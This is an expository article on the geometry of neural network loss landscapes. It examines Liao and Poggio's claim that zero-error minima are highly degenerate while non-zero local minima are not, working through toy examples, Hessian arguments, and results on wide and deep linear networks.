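# Degenerate zero-error minima and non-zero local minima in overparameterised neural networks

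## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, an engineer collects examples, each pairing an input with the output the network should give (the target), and starts from random weights. A loss function measures the mismatch between the network's outputs and the targets. The simplest, the squared loss, adds up the squared differences over all examples, so it is zero only when the network fits every target exactly. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per weight, and each step moves every weight downhill in proportion to its slope. Most practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slopes from a few examples at a time, so its steps are slightly noisy.

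A convex loss is shaped like a single bowl, so walking downhill always leads to the bottom. The loss of a network with hidden layers (layers of units between input and output) is not convex. It can have hollows whose floors lie well above the lowest point, and a downhill walk that enters one cannot get out. Yet the training of large networks usually ends at low error. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) calls this success "surprising and counterintuitive", and Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, still list explaining it among the central challenges for a mathematical theory of deep learning.

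In 2017 Qianli Liao and Tomaso Poggio, of the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT, argued that in networks with more weights than training examples, weight settings with zero error are very numerous and lie in regions that are flat in many directions. They also argued that local minima with non-zero error come to a point, and that training is more likely to end in a flat region than at a point. Testing these claims requires precise definitions of "flat" and "point".

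### Critical points and curvature

A critical point is a setting of the weights at which the loss has zero slope in every direction. Gradient descent that lands exactly on one stops there, whether or not the loss is low. The type of critical point depends mostly on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss along perpendicular directions in weight space, with positive values for upward curvature and negative values for downward. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the point is a local minimum, and every small move away from it raises the loss. A saddle is a critical point from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. A saddle is strict if at least one eigenvalue is negative.

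*The Critical Locus of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Cooper, 2020) calls a critical point degenerate when the Hessian there has at least one zero eigenvalue. "Highly degenerate" means that many eigenvalues are zero. A degenerate minimum can be isolated or part of a continuous set of minima. For example, the function w⁴ has zero curvature at w = 0, but that point is still a strict local minimum. A function that does not depend on w also has zero curvature in that direction, and its minima form a line. Minima that form a continuous curve must be degenerate, because the loss does not change along the curve. A non-degenerate critical point is always isolated, meaning that there is no other critical point close by.

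Poggio and Cooper (2020), in *Loss landscape*, also distinguish two kinds of critical point of the squared loss. The gradient is a sum with one term per example, and each term is that example's error multiplied by the slopes of the network's output with respect to the weights. At the first kind of critical point, every term is zero. All zero-error minima are of this kind because every error is zero. At the second kind, which includes the typical non-zero local minimum, the terms are not all zero but cancel each other.

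### A network with two weights

Take the smallest network that has a hidden layer: one input, one hidden unit, one output, and no non-linearity. It multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. Give it a single training example with input 1 and target 1. The loss is

L(a, b) = (ab − 1)².

The loss (ab − 1)² has partial derivatives 2(ab − 1)b and 2(ab − 1)a. Both are zero only when ab = 1 or a = b = 0. The points where ab = 1 form a hyperbola, and each of them fits the example exactly. The Hessian has diagonal entries 2b² and 2a² and off-diagonal entries 4ab − 2. On the hyperbola, the off-diagonal entries are 2 and the determinant is 4a²b² − 4 = 0, so the eigenvalues are 0 and 2(a² + b²).

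| Weights (a, b) | Loss | Hessian eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 4 and 0 |
| (2, 0.5) | 0 | 8.5 and 0 |
| (10, 0.1) | 0 | 200.02 and 0 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 2 and −2 |

Starting from (1, 1), raising both weights to 1.1 increases the loss to 0.0441, while raising one to 1.1 and lowering the other to 0.9 increases it only to 0.0001. The second move follows the zero-curvature direction, and the loss rises slightly because the step is straight and the hyperbola is curved. Moving along the hyperbola itself would keep the loss at zero. The origin is a strict saddle because the loss falls if a and b move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they do so with opposite signs.

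*The Thalweg and the Loss Landscape of Deep Linear Networks without Hessians* (2026) uses the same network to show how gradient descent moves. In the limit of very small steps, a² − b² stays constant, so each run follows a hyperbola away from the saddle and towards ab = 1. Only runs that start exactly on the line b = −a end at the saddle, and a random start has probability zero of falling on that line.

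The table also shows that the loss can curve steeply at a degenerate minimum. Every minimum on the curve has one zero eigenvalue, but the other grows without limit as the two weights become more unequal, as *Product-Stability* (2026) points out for this family of models. This matters in practice because gradient descent with step size η moves away from a minimum whose largest eigenvalue exceeds 2/η. With a step size of 0.1 the limit is 20, so a run can settle at (2, 0.5) but not at (10, 0.1). Authors use "flat" both for minima with many zero eigenvalues and for minima whose eigenvalues are small overall, but a minimum can have the first property without the second.

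Cooper (2018) proved in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks* that when a network has more weights than data points, its zero-error minima usually form a smooth surface whose dimension is the number of weights minus the number of data points. The example has two weights and one data point, so its zero-error minima form a curve, which has dimension 2 − 1 = 1.

With a third weight, the loss becomes (abc − 1)², and the critical points with non-zero error are now all the settings in which at least two weights are zero. These points form the three coordinate axes. All have loss 1 and are degenerate, and at the origin the entire Hessian is zero. They are saddles, so they do not contradict Liao and Poggio, whose claim concerns minima, but they show that critical points with non-zero error can also be degenerate. Cooper's 2020 paper describes their counterpart in deep non-linear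 networks, a continuous set of critical points at which one eigenvalue is positive and all the others are zero. Cooper notes that the known guarantees that gradient methods escape saddles require a negative eigenvalue, so they do not cover this set.

Neither toy network has a non-zero local minimum, so neither illustrates the full claim. Cooper draws a landscape that does at the start of the 2020 paper, with a single isolated local minimum and, separate from it, a smooth curve of global minima.

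### What researchers believed before 2017

In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, the paper that made gradient descent practical for many researchers, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) named local minima as the method's "most obvious drawback". They added that their networks very rarely got stuck in a poor local minimum, and that they had met the problem only in networks with just enough connections for the task. They thought that a few more connections created extra dimensions with paths around the barriers. The 2017 claim rests on the same intuition. Even so, the worry persisted. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) recall that in the late 1990s, when most machine-learning researchers had abandoned neural networks, the common view was that gradient descent would get trapped in poor local minima.

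By 2014 concern had shifted to saddles. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued from the theory of random functions that with very many weights it is exponentially unlikely for every direction at a high-loss critical point to curve upward. Nearly all such points should therefore be saddles, which slow training but don't end it. They then located critical points in a small network and found that, as predicted, those with higher error had a larger share of directions that curved downward. Their analysis of how optimisers behave near saddles assumed the saddles were non-degenerate, although the eigenvalues they measured clustered around zero. A year later LeCun and colleagues wrote that local minima "are not a serious issue in general". Liao and Poggio studied the minima themselves and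 the zero eigenvalues of their Hessians.

### Proposition 1

The claim dates from March 2017, when Liao and Poggio's Proposition 1 stated that there are "a very large number of zero-error minima", and that these are "highly degenerate unlike the local non-zero minima". They reached it by comparing the number of equations with the number of unknown weights, using polynomials in place of the network's usual non-linear units. The journal version, Poggio and Liao's *Theory II* (2018), adds at the end that the non-zero minima "are usually not degenerate". The word "usually" makes the claim weaker, since one degenerate non-zero minimum would refute the 2017 wording but not the 2018 wording.

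Together with the conclusion its authors drew from it, the proposition comes to three statements, which can be true or false separately:

1. Zero-error minima are very numerous and highly degenerate.
2. Non-zero local minima are not degenerate, or usually not.
3. Gradient descent tends to end at zero-error minima because of this difference.

The statement about zero-error minima assumes that they exist. Poggio and Liao allow for the case in which the fitting equations contradict one another, so no weights solve them all. For networks that can fit their data, the question is how many solutions there are and how many zero eigenvalues the Hessian has at each one.

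The claim about non-zero minima is easier to refute. A non-degenerate critical point is isolated, so any continuous family of non-zero local minima would be a counterexample. Poggio and Liao's evidence for the shape of these minima is entirely theoretical. They trained a convolutional network (a type built for images) on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and report finding no local minima, even with full-batch gradient descent, which computes the slopes from all the examples at once and so has no sampling noise. A later paper from the same group, *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks* (2019), makes a much weaker claim about a different loss, the exponential. It says that critical points that are not global minima "cannot be completely degenerate", meaning that their eigenvalues cannot all be zero. A local minimum with a thousand weights and 999 zero eigenvalues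 would be consistent with the 2019 claim but would contradict the 2017 one.

Poggio and Liao assert that SGD finds global minima with high probability "because they are degenerate", arguing that its noise makes it favour regions of large volume. *Theory of Deep Learning IIb* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2018) presents the same idea as a conjecture, which seems the fairer label. Even if both statements about the minima hold, the claim about SGD needs a separate argument, because we can't tell from the number of zero eigenvalues at the point where training ends which starting points lead there.

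### Overparameterised networks and the two losses

Two ambiguities run through the evidence on all this, and both can make a result look more relevant than it is.

The word "overparameterised" has two meanings. Liao and Poggio used it to mean having more weights than data. K is the number of weights, N is the number of training examples and b is the number of outputs per example. Exact fitting imposes bN conditions, and a network is overparameterised in this sense when K is greater than bN. Poggio and Liao's CIFAR-10 network had 188,810 weights for 50,000 images, but fitting ten exact output values for each image would impose 500,000 conditions. Classifying every image correctly is less demanding, so the network could still reach zero classification error, but comparing the number of weights with the number of conditions does not explain why.

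Cooper distinguishes three degrees of overparameterisation in this sense. In mild overparameterisation, K exceeds N by no more than a constant factor. In "very wide" networks, every hidden layer has more units than there are training examples, and in "extremely wide" ones, the width grows as a polynomial in N. The mild case is the most realistic and the least understood theoretically, and many of the strong theorems require one of the other two.

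Researchers who work in the teacher-student setting use "overparameterised" differently. They train one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a fixed network, the teacher. Huang and colleagues call the student overparameterised when it has more hidden units than the teacher, and point out that this can differ from how practitioners use the term. Their definition does not depend on the number of training examples.

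The term "loss" is also ambiguous. The empirical loss is the average error on the training set, which training lowers directly. The population loss is the expected error over the whole distribution the examples come from. Engineers cannot compute it for real data because they do not know the distribution, but theorists can when they choose the distribution themselves. Teacher-student studies often work with the population loss for this reason.

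The same model and true rule can have degenerate minima under the empirical loss and a non-degenerate minimum under the population loss. For example, if a straight line ux + v is fitted to one example, x = 1 with target 1, the empirical loss is (u + v − 1)². This is zero all along the line u + v = 1, and its Hessian has eigenvalues 4 and 0, so the minima are degenerate. If the true rule is "output equals input" and inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the population loss is (u − 1)² + v². Its only minimum is at u = 1 and v = 0, where the Hessian eigenvalues are both 2, so the minimum is non-degenerate.

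Degenerate minima of a population loss therefore need a source other than a shortage of data. In a student wider than its teacher, that source is spare hidden units, which the network can arrange in many ways without changing its output. When student and teacher have equal width, Huang and colleagues find that training often stops at one of a discrete set of non-zero loss levels. Those networks are not overparameterised in either sense, so Proposition 1 does not cover the minima they get stuck in.

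## Counting equations and unknowns

The argument for Proposition 1 treats fitting the training data as solving a system of equations. A network with one output fits its data perfectly when its output on each training example equals that example's target, so each example supplies one equation, and the weights are the unknowns. Two linear equations in three unknowns usually have a line of solutions. Liao and Poggio (2017), in *Theory of Deep Learning II*, similarly expect that when a large network has more weights than equations, its weights can vary while it still fits the data. A network's equations are not linear, though, and most of the argument deals with that difficulty.

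### From ReLUs to polynomials

Liao and Poggio study networks of ReLUs (rectified linear units), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The classical theorems on counting solutions apply to polynomials, and a ReLU is not a polynomial because its graph has a corner at zero. Liao and Poggio therefore replace each ReLU with a polynomial of degree l that closely approximates it over a bounded range of inputs. Since sums, products and compositions of polynomials are polynomials, the output of the altered network is a polynomial in its weights, and fitting N examples means solving N polynomial equations in K unknowns.

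They put the degree of each equation at l^d for a network with d layers, since each layer raises the output of the one below to the power l. (The true degree is a little higher, because a layer's own weights multiply its inputs before the power acts on them. With l = 2 and four layers it is 30, not 16. Nothing in the argument turns on the difference.)

Bezout's theorem applies when there are as many equations as unknowns. If such a system has finitely many solutions, their number is at most the product of the degrees of the equations. For example, a line and a circle, with degrees 1 and 2, meet in at most two points. For N equations of degree l^d, the product is l^(Nd). This bound includes complex solutions, but a network's weights must be real numbers. For real solutions, Liao and Poggio use an estimate from Michael Shub and Stephen Smale, l^(Nd/2), which is the square root of Bezout's number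 and gives the average number of real solutions when the coefficients are suitably random. With l = 2, d = 4 and N = 50,000, the estimate they quote for CIFAR-10 is 2^100,000, a number with more than 30,000 digits.

When the number of weights K exceeds the number of examples N, the solutions are no longer separate points. If the system has any complex solutions, they form a set of dimension at least K − N, and exactly K − N with probability one if the system is random. Liao and Poggio picture many-dimensional regions of zero error, as many as the number of separate solutions Bezout's theorem allows when K = N. The minima in such a region are therefore degenerate.

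### What the bound leaves open

Bezout's number is an upper bound, and a system may have no solutions at all. The circles x² + y² = 1 and x² + y² = 4 each have degree 2, so the bound is four, but they never meet, because subtracting one equation from the other gives 0 = 3. By Hilbert's Nullstellensatz, a polynomial system has no complex solution exactly when some combination of its equations reduces to 0 = 1. For inconsistent systems, Liao and Poggio say only that global minima with similar properties seem likely to exist.

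This problem can occur even when weights far outnumber equations. A network with one input, one output and a single hidden layer of 1,000 units, each applying a polynomial of degree 2, has 3,001 weights, including the constant offsets (biases). Whatever their values, the output is a quadratic function of the input, so the network has, in effect, only three parameters. No parabola passes through four points chosen at random, so fitting them gives four equations in 3,001 unknowns with no solution. Constantinescu and Popescu (2024) prove in *Approximation and interpolation of deep neural networks* that a single hidden layer of polynomial units, however wide, can fit arbitrary targets only up to some number of examples, which depends on the degree and the number of inputs. Adding layers raises that limit because each further layer multiplies the degree. Poggio and Liao remark in the journal version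 that counting a deep network's effective parameters "is tricky".

Restricting the weights to real numbers causes a further problem. The equation a² + b² = 0 has two unknowns, and its complex solutions form two lines, but its only real solution is the origin. Discussing the 2017 argument in *The Loss Surface Of Deep Linear Networks*, Mehta, Chen and colleagues (2018) note that a system that appears underdetermined may have only isolated solutions. They add that when unknowns outnumber equations, Bezout's number gives only an upper bound on the number of connected pieces in the solution set.

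Replacing the ReLU with a polynomial is also a problem, because two functions can be close without having a similar number of zeros. The ReLU is zero for every negative input, so it has infinitely many zeros, while a polynomial of degree l that approximates it has at most l. Liao and Poggio concede that their approximation argument is only qualitative for this reason. They fall back on studying the polynomial network itself, on the grounds that it trained much like the ReLU network in their simulations. This is a reasonable defence of the polynomial model, but it does not show that the count of 2^100,000 regions applies to ReLU networks, and it does not resolve the problem of inconsistent equations.

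### Why zero error forces flat directions

Degeneracy at zero error does not actually need polynomials, Bezout or randomness. It follows from differentiating the squared loss twice. Write f_i for the network's output on example i and e_i for the error, f_i minus the target. The loss is the sum of e_i², and its Hessian is

H = 2 Σ ∇f_i ∇f_iᵀ + 2 Σ e_i ∇²f_i.

Each term of the first sum is the outer product of a gradient with itself. It contributes upward curvature along that gradient and none in any perpendicular direction, so its rank, the number of independent directions in which it has any effect, is 1. The second sum contains the curvature of the outputs, weighted by the errors e_i. At a zero-error minimum every e_i is zero, so the second sum is zero. The Hessian is then a sum of N matrices of rank 1, or bN of them if each example has b outputs, so its rank is at most bN and at least K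 − bN of its eigenvalues are zero.

At the minimum (1, 1) of the two-weight loss (ab − 1)², the gradient of the output ab is (1, 1). Twice the outer product of this gradient with itself is a 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are all 2, and its eigenvalues are 4 and 0, as in the earlier table. The derivation assumes only that the outputs have second derivatives near the minimum. ReLU networks meet this condition wherever no unit's input is exactly zero on a training example.

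The same formula gives a reason to expect non-zero minima to differ. Where errors remain, the second sum can, but need not, supply curvature in the K − bN directions that the first sum may leave flat. At a local minimum no eigenvalue of the Hessian is negative, and Weyl's inequality for sums of matrices implies that at least K − bN of them are no larger than the top eigenvalue of the second sum. That top eigenvalue is small if the errors are small and the second derivatives moderate. A non-zero minimum with a very low loss therefore has nearly as many almost-flat directions as a zero-error one, and the contrast in Proposition 1 can be sharp only for minima with substantial error.

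### When the solutions form a surface

A zero eigenvalue need not mean that the loss stays constant along some path, as the example of w⁴ showed. Cooper's 2018 theorem resolves this for networks with smooth activations. The N errors together define a function from the K weights to a list of N numbers, and the zero-error minima are the weights that this function sends to (0, …, 0). If the N gradients ∇f_i are linearly independent at every such minimum, then by the implicit function theorem the minima form a smooth surface of dimension K − N, and the Hessian at each one has exactly N positive eigenvalues and K − N zeros.

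Cooper gets the independence from Sard's theorem, which implies that almost every list of N numbers has the required property. If (0, …, 0) is an exception, adding an arbitrarily small amount to each target moves the problem to a list that has the property. This is what "generically" means in the theorem. For example, if the target in the two-weight network is 0 instead of 1, the loss is (ab)² and the zero-error minima are the two axes, which cross at the origin, where the whole Hessian is zero. If the target is 0.001, the minima form the two branches of a hyperbola, a smooth curve with one zero Hessian eigenvalue at each point. With b outputs per example, the dimension of the set of zero-error minima becomes K − bN.

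The theorem allows the surface to be empty, as it is for the 3,001-weight network above. To rule this out Cooper proves that a network whose last hidden layer has at least N units can fit any N distinct inputs. With one hidden layer the construction goes as follows:

1. Project all the inputs onto a line so that they land on N different points, and number them from left to right.
2. Give unit j a bias that places its threshold just before point j. It is then active on example j and on every later one, and silent on the earlier ones.
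3. The table of unit activities, with examples as rows and units as columns, has zeros above the diagonal and none on it, so it has an inverse. Solve for the output weights that give the required targets.

This works for ReLU-like activations, and Constantinescu and Popescu extend it to almost any activation, including discontinuous ones. For a single hidden layer, they exclude only polynomials of degree N − 2 or lower. Neither result shows that width N is necessary, and Cooper (2020) expects zero-error minima to appear in much narrower networks.

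### The CIFAR-10 network

Liao and Poggio trained a network with 188,810 weights on 50,000 images. If each image imposed one condition on the weights, the Hessian at every zero-error minimum would have at least 138,810 zero eigenvalues, so these minima would be highly degenerate.

Regression on ten target values per image, though, imposes 500,000 conditions. K − bN is then negative, so the rank bound no longer forces even one zero eigenvalue, and in general one would expect no exact solution. The network also can't rely on a wide last hidden layer to fit the targets, since 50,000 units fully connected to ten outputs would need 500,000 weights for those connections alone. Liao and Poggio describe their regression analysis as a lower bound on the number of solutions to the classification problem, because weights that hit all the targets also get all the classes right. For this network and ten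 targets per image, that lower bound is probably zero. Elsewhere they mention training networks with about 60 times as many weights as data, which would be more than enough for ten conditions per image.

The second mismatch is that the theory is about the squared loss, while the CIFAR-10 network minimised cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It reaches zero only when that probability is exactly 1, which the standard output formula can't produce with finite weights, because the score for the correct class would have to be infinitely far above the rest. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up its weights keeps lowering the loss, so there is no zero-error minimum at which to count eigenvalues.

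*Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks*, the 2019 review from the same group, accepts this for losses of the exponential type. It places the global minima at infinite weights, where the entire Hessian is zero. This degeneracy has little to do with having more weights than data. For example, a model with a single weight w and two examples in the positive class, with inputs 1 and 2, has exponential loss e^(−w) + e^(−2w). The loss falls from 0.50 at w = 1 to 0.007 at w = 5, and the loss, slope and curvature all approach zero as w grows, even though the model has fewer weights than examples.

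The result changes again if we count mistakes instead of measuring loss. If the network classifies every image correctly with some margin, any sufficiently small change to the weights leaves all the labels correct. The perfect classifiers then fill whole regions of weight space, and the number of mistakes is constant in all K directions around them. Liao and Poggio note this in passing, but it is probably the more relevant fact for the network they trained.

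### The equations for non-zero minima

For minima with non-zero error, Liao and Poggio count the conditions for a critical point. The gradient of the squared loss is zero when

Σ e_i ∇f_i = 0.

This is an equation between vectors with K entries, so it gives K equations in K unknowns. Such a system generally has isolated solutions, just as two curves in a plane generally cross at points. All the zero-error minima solve it, and Liao and Poggio conclude that it has additional solutions that are non-degenerate "in the general case".

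A small example behaves just as they expect. Take two weights a and b, let r = a² + b², and suppose that the error on the only training example is

g = 1 + r − r²/4,

so that the loss is g². This is a polynomial network of the 2017 kind: two hidden units square their inputs, an output unit turns their sum s into s − s²/4, and the training example has input 1 and target −1. With two weights and one example, the network is overparameterised. Its critical points are the origin and two circles around it.

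| Critical points | r | Loss | Hessian eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 0 | 1 | 4 and 4 |
| Inner circle (a ridge) | 2 | 4 | −16 and 0 |
| Outer circle | 2 + 2√2 ≈ 4.83 | 0 | about 77 and 0 |

The origin is an isolated, non-degenerate local minimum with loss 1. The outer circle consists of degenerate zero-error minima. The equation g = 0 has a second root, r = 2 − 2√2, but no real weights satisfy it because r is a sum of squares and this root is negative. Bezout's count would include the complex solutions at this root.

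Both statements about minima in Proposition 1 hold in this example, but gradient descent can still get stuck. With very small steps, every run that starts inside the ridge, a disc of area 2π, ends at the origin. If both starting weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution, 63% of runs start inside this disc. Contrary to what "flat" suggests, the curvature across the outer circle is almost twenty times the curvature at the origin. A step size of 0.1 prevents gradient descent from settling at minima with eigenvalues above 20, so it can settle only at the bad minimum at the origin.

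Whether larger networks follow this pattern depends on what "the general case" means. A general system of K equations in K unknowns has only isolated solutions, but the gradient equations of an overparameterised network have a solution set of dimension K − bN whenever the data can be fitted. These equations are therefore not general, and one cannot simply assume that they behave generally away from the zero-error minima. In the appendix to the 2017 memo, a corollary just before Proposition 1 states that non-zero minima "exist with higher dimensionality than the zero-error global minima". Read literally, this contradicts the proposition. Most likely, "dimensionality" here refers to the number of equations, which is K for a critical point and N for a perfect fit.

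Cooper used Sard's theorem to show that perturbing the bN targets can put the bN fitting equations in general position. The same argument does not work for critical points, which must satisfy K equations, because perturbing bN targets cannot shift K equations independently when K is larger than bN. The surplus of weights that produces the zero-error surface therefore also blocks the corresponding proof for non-zero minima.

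### Stationary points of deep linear networks

One way to obtain K independent perturbations is to add a small penalty for each weight. Mehta and colleagues do this for deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies by a matrix of weights. Their loss is already a polynomial, so it needs no approximation. They use the usual penalty on squared weights but give each weight its own coefficient. They prove that for almost every choice of coefficients, all critical points at which no weight is zero are isolated and non-degenerate.

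The theorem gives the condition that Proposition 1 requires for non-zero minima, but it also applies to global minima. In one case from Mehta and colleagues, with four weights and five training examples, the critical points without a penalty are an isolated saddle, a curve of saddles and a curve of global minima. Adding a small penalty leaves five real critical points, two of them global minima and three of them saddles. So the perturbation that would make non-zero minima isolated in general also isolates the global minima, which removes the contrast between them. Engineers normally use a single penalty coefficient for all the weights. This is a weaker perturbation, and Mehta and colleagues describe a network that still has a curve of minima with this penalty.

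In the unpenalised example, a single hidden unit cannot fit the five examples, so the loss along the curve of global minima is above zero. The minima are still degenerate, which shows that errors in the fit need not remove flat directions. Proposition 1 does not cover these minima because they are global and the network is not overparameterised.

Because all the critical points were isolated, Mehta and colleagues could count them. They started from an easy polynomial system with as many solutions as the theoretical bound, gradually deformed it into the gradient equations, and tracked every solution as the system changed. Unless it fails numerically, this procedure finds every isolated complex solution. They repeated it for 1,000 random draws of data and penalties in each setting. All the networks in the table have two units in each hidden layer.

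| Hidden layers | Inputs / outputs | Examples | Weights | Bezout bound | Complex stationary points | Most real ones in any draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 / 2 | 1 | 8 | 6,561 | 33 | 9 |
| 1 | 10 / 2 | 1 | 24 | about 282 billion | 33 | 9 |
| 1 | 2 / 2 | 5 | 8 | 6,561 | 225 | 29 |
| 1 | 3 / 3 | 5 | 12 | 531,441 | 2,537 | 73 |
| 2 | 2 / 2 | 1 | 12 | about 244 million | 641 | 65 |

Raising the number of inputs from two to ten multiplies the bound by 43 million but does not change the number of stationary points. The equations contain only a few of the terms that a polynomial of their degree could have, and Bezout's theorem does not account for this. The BKK bound, a sharper classical bound that does, gives 640,000 for the network with 24 weights, which is still far more than the actual number. *Complex Critical Points of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2023) continues this work. It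 improves the bound for one hidden layer and one example, and classifies the patterns of zero weights that occur at critical points.

The figure of 2^100,000 rests on the square-root estimate for random polynomials, and a similar estimate is also far too high for the networks that Mehta and colleagues studied. For their network with 24 weights, it predicts about 1.3 million real stationary points on average, but no draw had more than nine. They counted stationary points of a penalised loss, not perfect fits, and their networks are tiny and linear. Still, a method that is more than 100,000 times too high with 24 weights cannot be relied on for a network with 188,810. The surplus of weights is a good reason to expect infinitely many zero-error minima whenever any exist, but there is no comparable support for the claim that they form an astronomical number of separate regions.

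Penalised linear networks can also have local minima that are not global, though earlier proofs had shown that unpenalised ones cannot. In one draw with twelve weights and five examples, Mehta and colleagues found minima at losses of 7.137 and 7.168. With one hidden layer and one example, all 13,000 draws had only global minima.

### Non-zero minima that stay flat

In some networks, non-zero minima are never isolated, whatever the training data. The simplest case is a single neuron with more inputs than training examples. Its output depends on the weights only through the weighted sum of its inputs, so moving the weights in a direction perpendicular to all N training input vectors does not change the loss. With p inputs there are at least p − N independent directions like this, and the loss is flat along them everywhere in weight space, including at non-zero minima.

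This is enough for a counterexample to the 2017 wording. Suppose a neuron has two weights and the activation s³ − 3s, and is trained on one example with input (1, 0) and target −3. Its error is w₁³ − 3w₁ + 3, which doesn't depend on the second weight.

| Minima | Loss | Hessian eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| The line w₁ ≈ −2.10 | 0 | about 211 and 0 |
| The line w₁ = 1 | 1 | 12 and 0 |

The network has more weights than examples and a polynomial activation, and its non-zero local minima are exactly as degenerate as its zero-error minima. Small changes to the input or the target tilt or shift the two lines of minima without breaking them up, so the degeneracy does not depend on a special choice of data. The 2018 wording, that non-zero local minima are "usually not degenerate", is therefore also wrong for this network.

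Larger networks have flat directions at non-zero critical points, often because of symmetries among the units. For example, Liao and Poggio's CIFAR-10 network uses batch normalisation, which rescales each hidden unit's activity to a standard size. Multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights by the same positive number therefore leaves the output unchanged, so every critical point of the network's loss is degenerate, whatever its error.

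By 2019 the group had changed its position. Under Conjecture 1 in *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks*, the other critical points, both saddles and local minima, are also degenerate, but they lie on sets of much lower dimension than the zero-error minima. Cooper's results give this some support for saddles. The dimension of the continuous set of saddles with a single positive eigenvalue is less than K by an amount that grows with the square of the width, while the dimension of the zero-error surface is less than K by bN at any width. However, those saddles have K − 1 zero eigenvalues, more than the zero-error minima have.

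For local minima, the perpendicular-direction argument also works in the last layer. With the earlier layers fixed, the outputs depend on the final weights only through the activities of the last hidden layer. If that layer has m units, each output has m + 1 final weights including its bias, and N examples can constrain at most N combinations of them. The Hessian therefore has at least (m + 1 − N)b zero eigenvalues at every local minimum. This number is positive when m ≥ N, and Cooper's construction guarantees that zero-error minima exist from the same width. In networks that wide, every local minimum is degenerate, whether or not its error is zero. Proposition 1 can hold there only if it compares how many flat directions each kind of minimum has, or if there are no non-zero local minima.

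## Proofs about whether wide networks have non-zero local minima

Theorists tried for decades to prove that networks have no non-zero local minima. They proved this for networks without non-linear units. For wide non-linear networks they proved only that there is always a path to the lowest loss along which the loss never increases. In 2019 a counterexample showed that these networks can have non-zero local minima.

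### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by a chain of weight matrices, so it can only compute linear functions, but its loss is still not convex. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved in the 1980s that, under the squared loss and mild conditions on the data, every local minimum of such a network with one hidden layer is a global minimum. Kenji Kawaguchi extended this to any depth in 2016. *Depth creates no more spurious local minima* (Zhang, 2020) removed the remaining conditions, so the result holds for any inputs, targets and widths, even when the best linear fit has errors.

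Zhang's proof splits the chain of matrices at its narrowest layer into two products, A and B. If either has less than full rank, some layers can change without changing the network's output, and some such change makes the gradient non-zero unless the point was a global minimum. If both have full rank, changing only the last matrix can produce any small change in A, and changing only the first can produce any small change in B. A non-zero local minimum of the deep network would therefore give a non-zero local minimum of the network with a single hidden layer, which has none.

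These networks still have saddles. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, summarise the known results that every saddle is strict in networks with up to three layers and that non-strict saddles appear in deeper ones. The layer count has to include the input layer, because (abc − 1)² has three weights in a chain and already has a non-strict saddle at the origin, where its Hessian is zero. The statement about non-zero minima in Proposition 1 is vacuously true for these networks, because they have no such minima.

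### Why a wide layer leaves a way down

Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018), in *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes*, proved that a network with one hidden layer of at least N units has no bad valleys, meaning that from any weights, a continuous path leads to a global minimum without the loss rising. The result holds for any continuous activation and any loss that is convex in the network's outputs.

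To see why, write the hidden units' activities as a table with one row per example and one column per unit. For an activation that permits an exact fit, a path has three stages:

1. If the table has rank below N, some column is a combination of the others, because there are at least N columns. Reduce that unit's output weight to zero and adjust the other output weights to compensate. The outputs and the loss stay the same.
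2. The unit now has no influence on the output, so its incoming weights can move freely. Move them until its column is no longer a combination of the others, which raises the rank by one. Repeat both stages until the rank is N.
3. Some output weights now fit every target exactly. Move the output weights towards them in a straight line. Every error shrinks in the same proportion, so the squared loss falls steadily to zero.

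With an activation that cannot reach rank N, such as a low-degree polynomial, the same moves lead to the best fit the activation allows. For some polynomials, a much smaller width is enough. Venturi and colleagues show that with squaring units, one output and the squared loss, 2p + 1 units are enough for p inputs, regardless of the number of examples.

Ding, Li and Sun (2019) mention a small example in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*. The network has one unit that squares its input, with input weight w and output weight v. It is trained on one example with input 1 and target 1, so the loss is (vw² − 1)². At v = −1 and w = 0 the loss is 1. Small changes to w make the output negative and raise the loss, while small changes to v alone have no effect, so this is a non-zero local minimum. Its Hessian eigenvalues are 4 and 0. The weights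 can leave this minimum without the loss rising, because raising v to 0 and then w to 1 keeps the loss at 1, and then raising v to 1 lowers it to zero.

Li, Ding and Sun (2018), in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks*, proved a similar theorem for networks of any depth. It requires that the last hidden layer have at least N units, that the activations be continuous, that the loss be convex in the outputs, and that at least one input coordinate have a different value for every example. They first consider a class of smooth activations for which almost every setting of the hidden weights gives a table of rank N. After an arbitrarily small change to the weights, there is then a path along which the loss strictly decreases. They extend the result to all continuous activations by approximation, and conclude that the loss has no strict non-zero local minimum and no bounded plateau surrounded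 by higher loss.

*On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) shows that one hidden layer with more than N units, where N is the number of examples, rules out bad valleys for a class of deep networks, even if that layer is not the last one. The networks have piecewise linear activations such as the leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs. The paper also proves that the weight settings with loss below any given level form one connected set when the first hidden layer has 2N units and no later layer is wider than the one before it. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) reduces the requirement to N + 1 units and notes that the set can be disconnected with N units.

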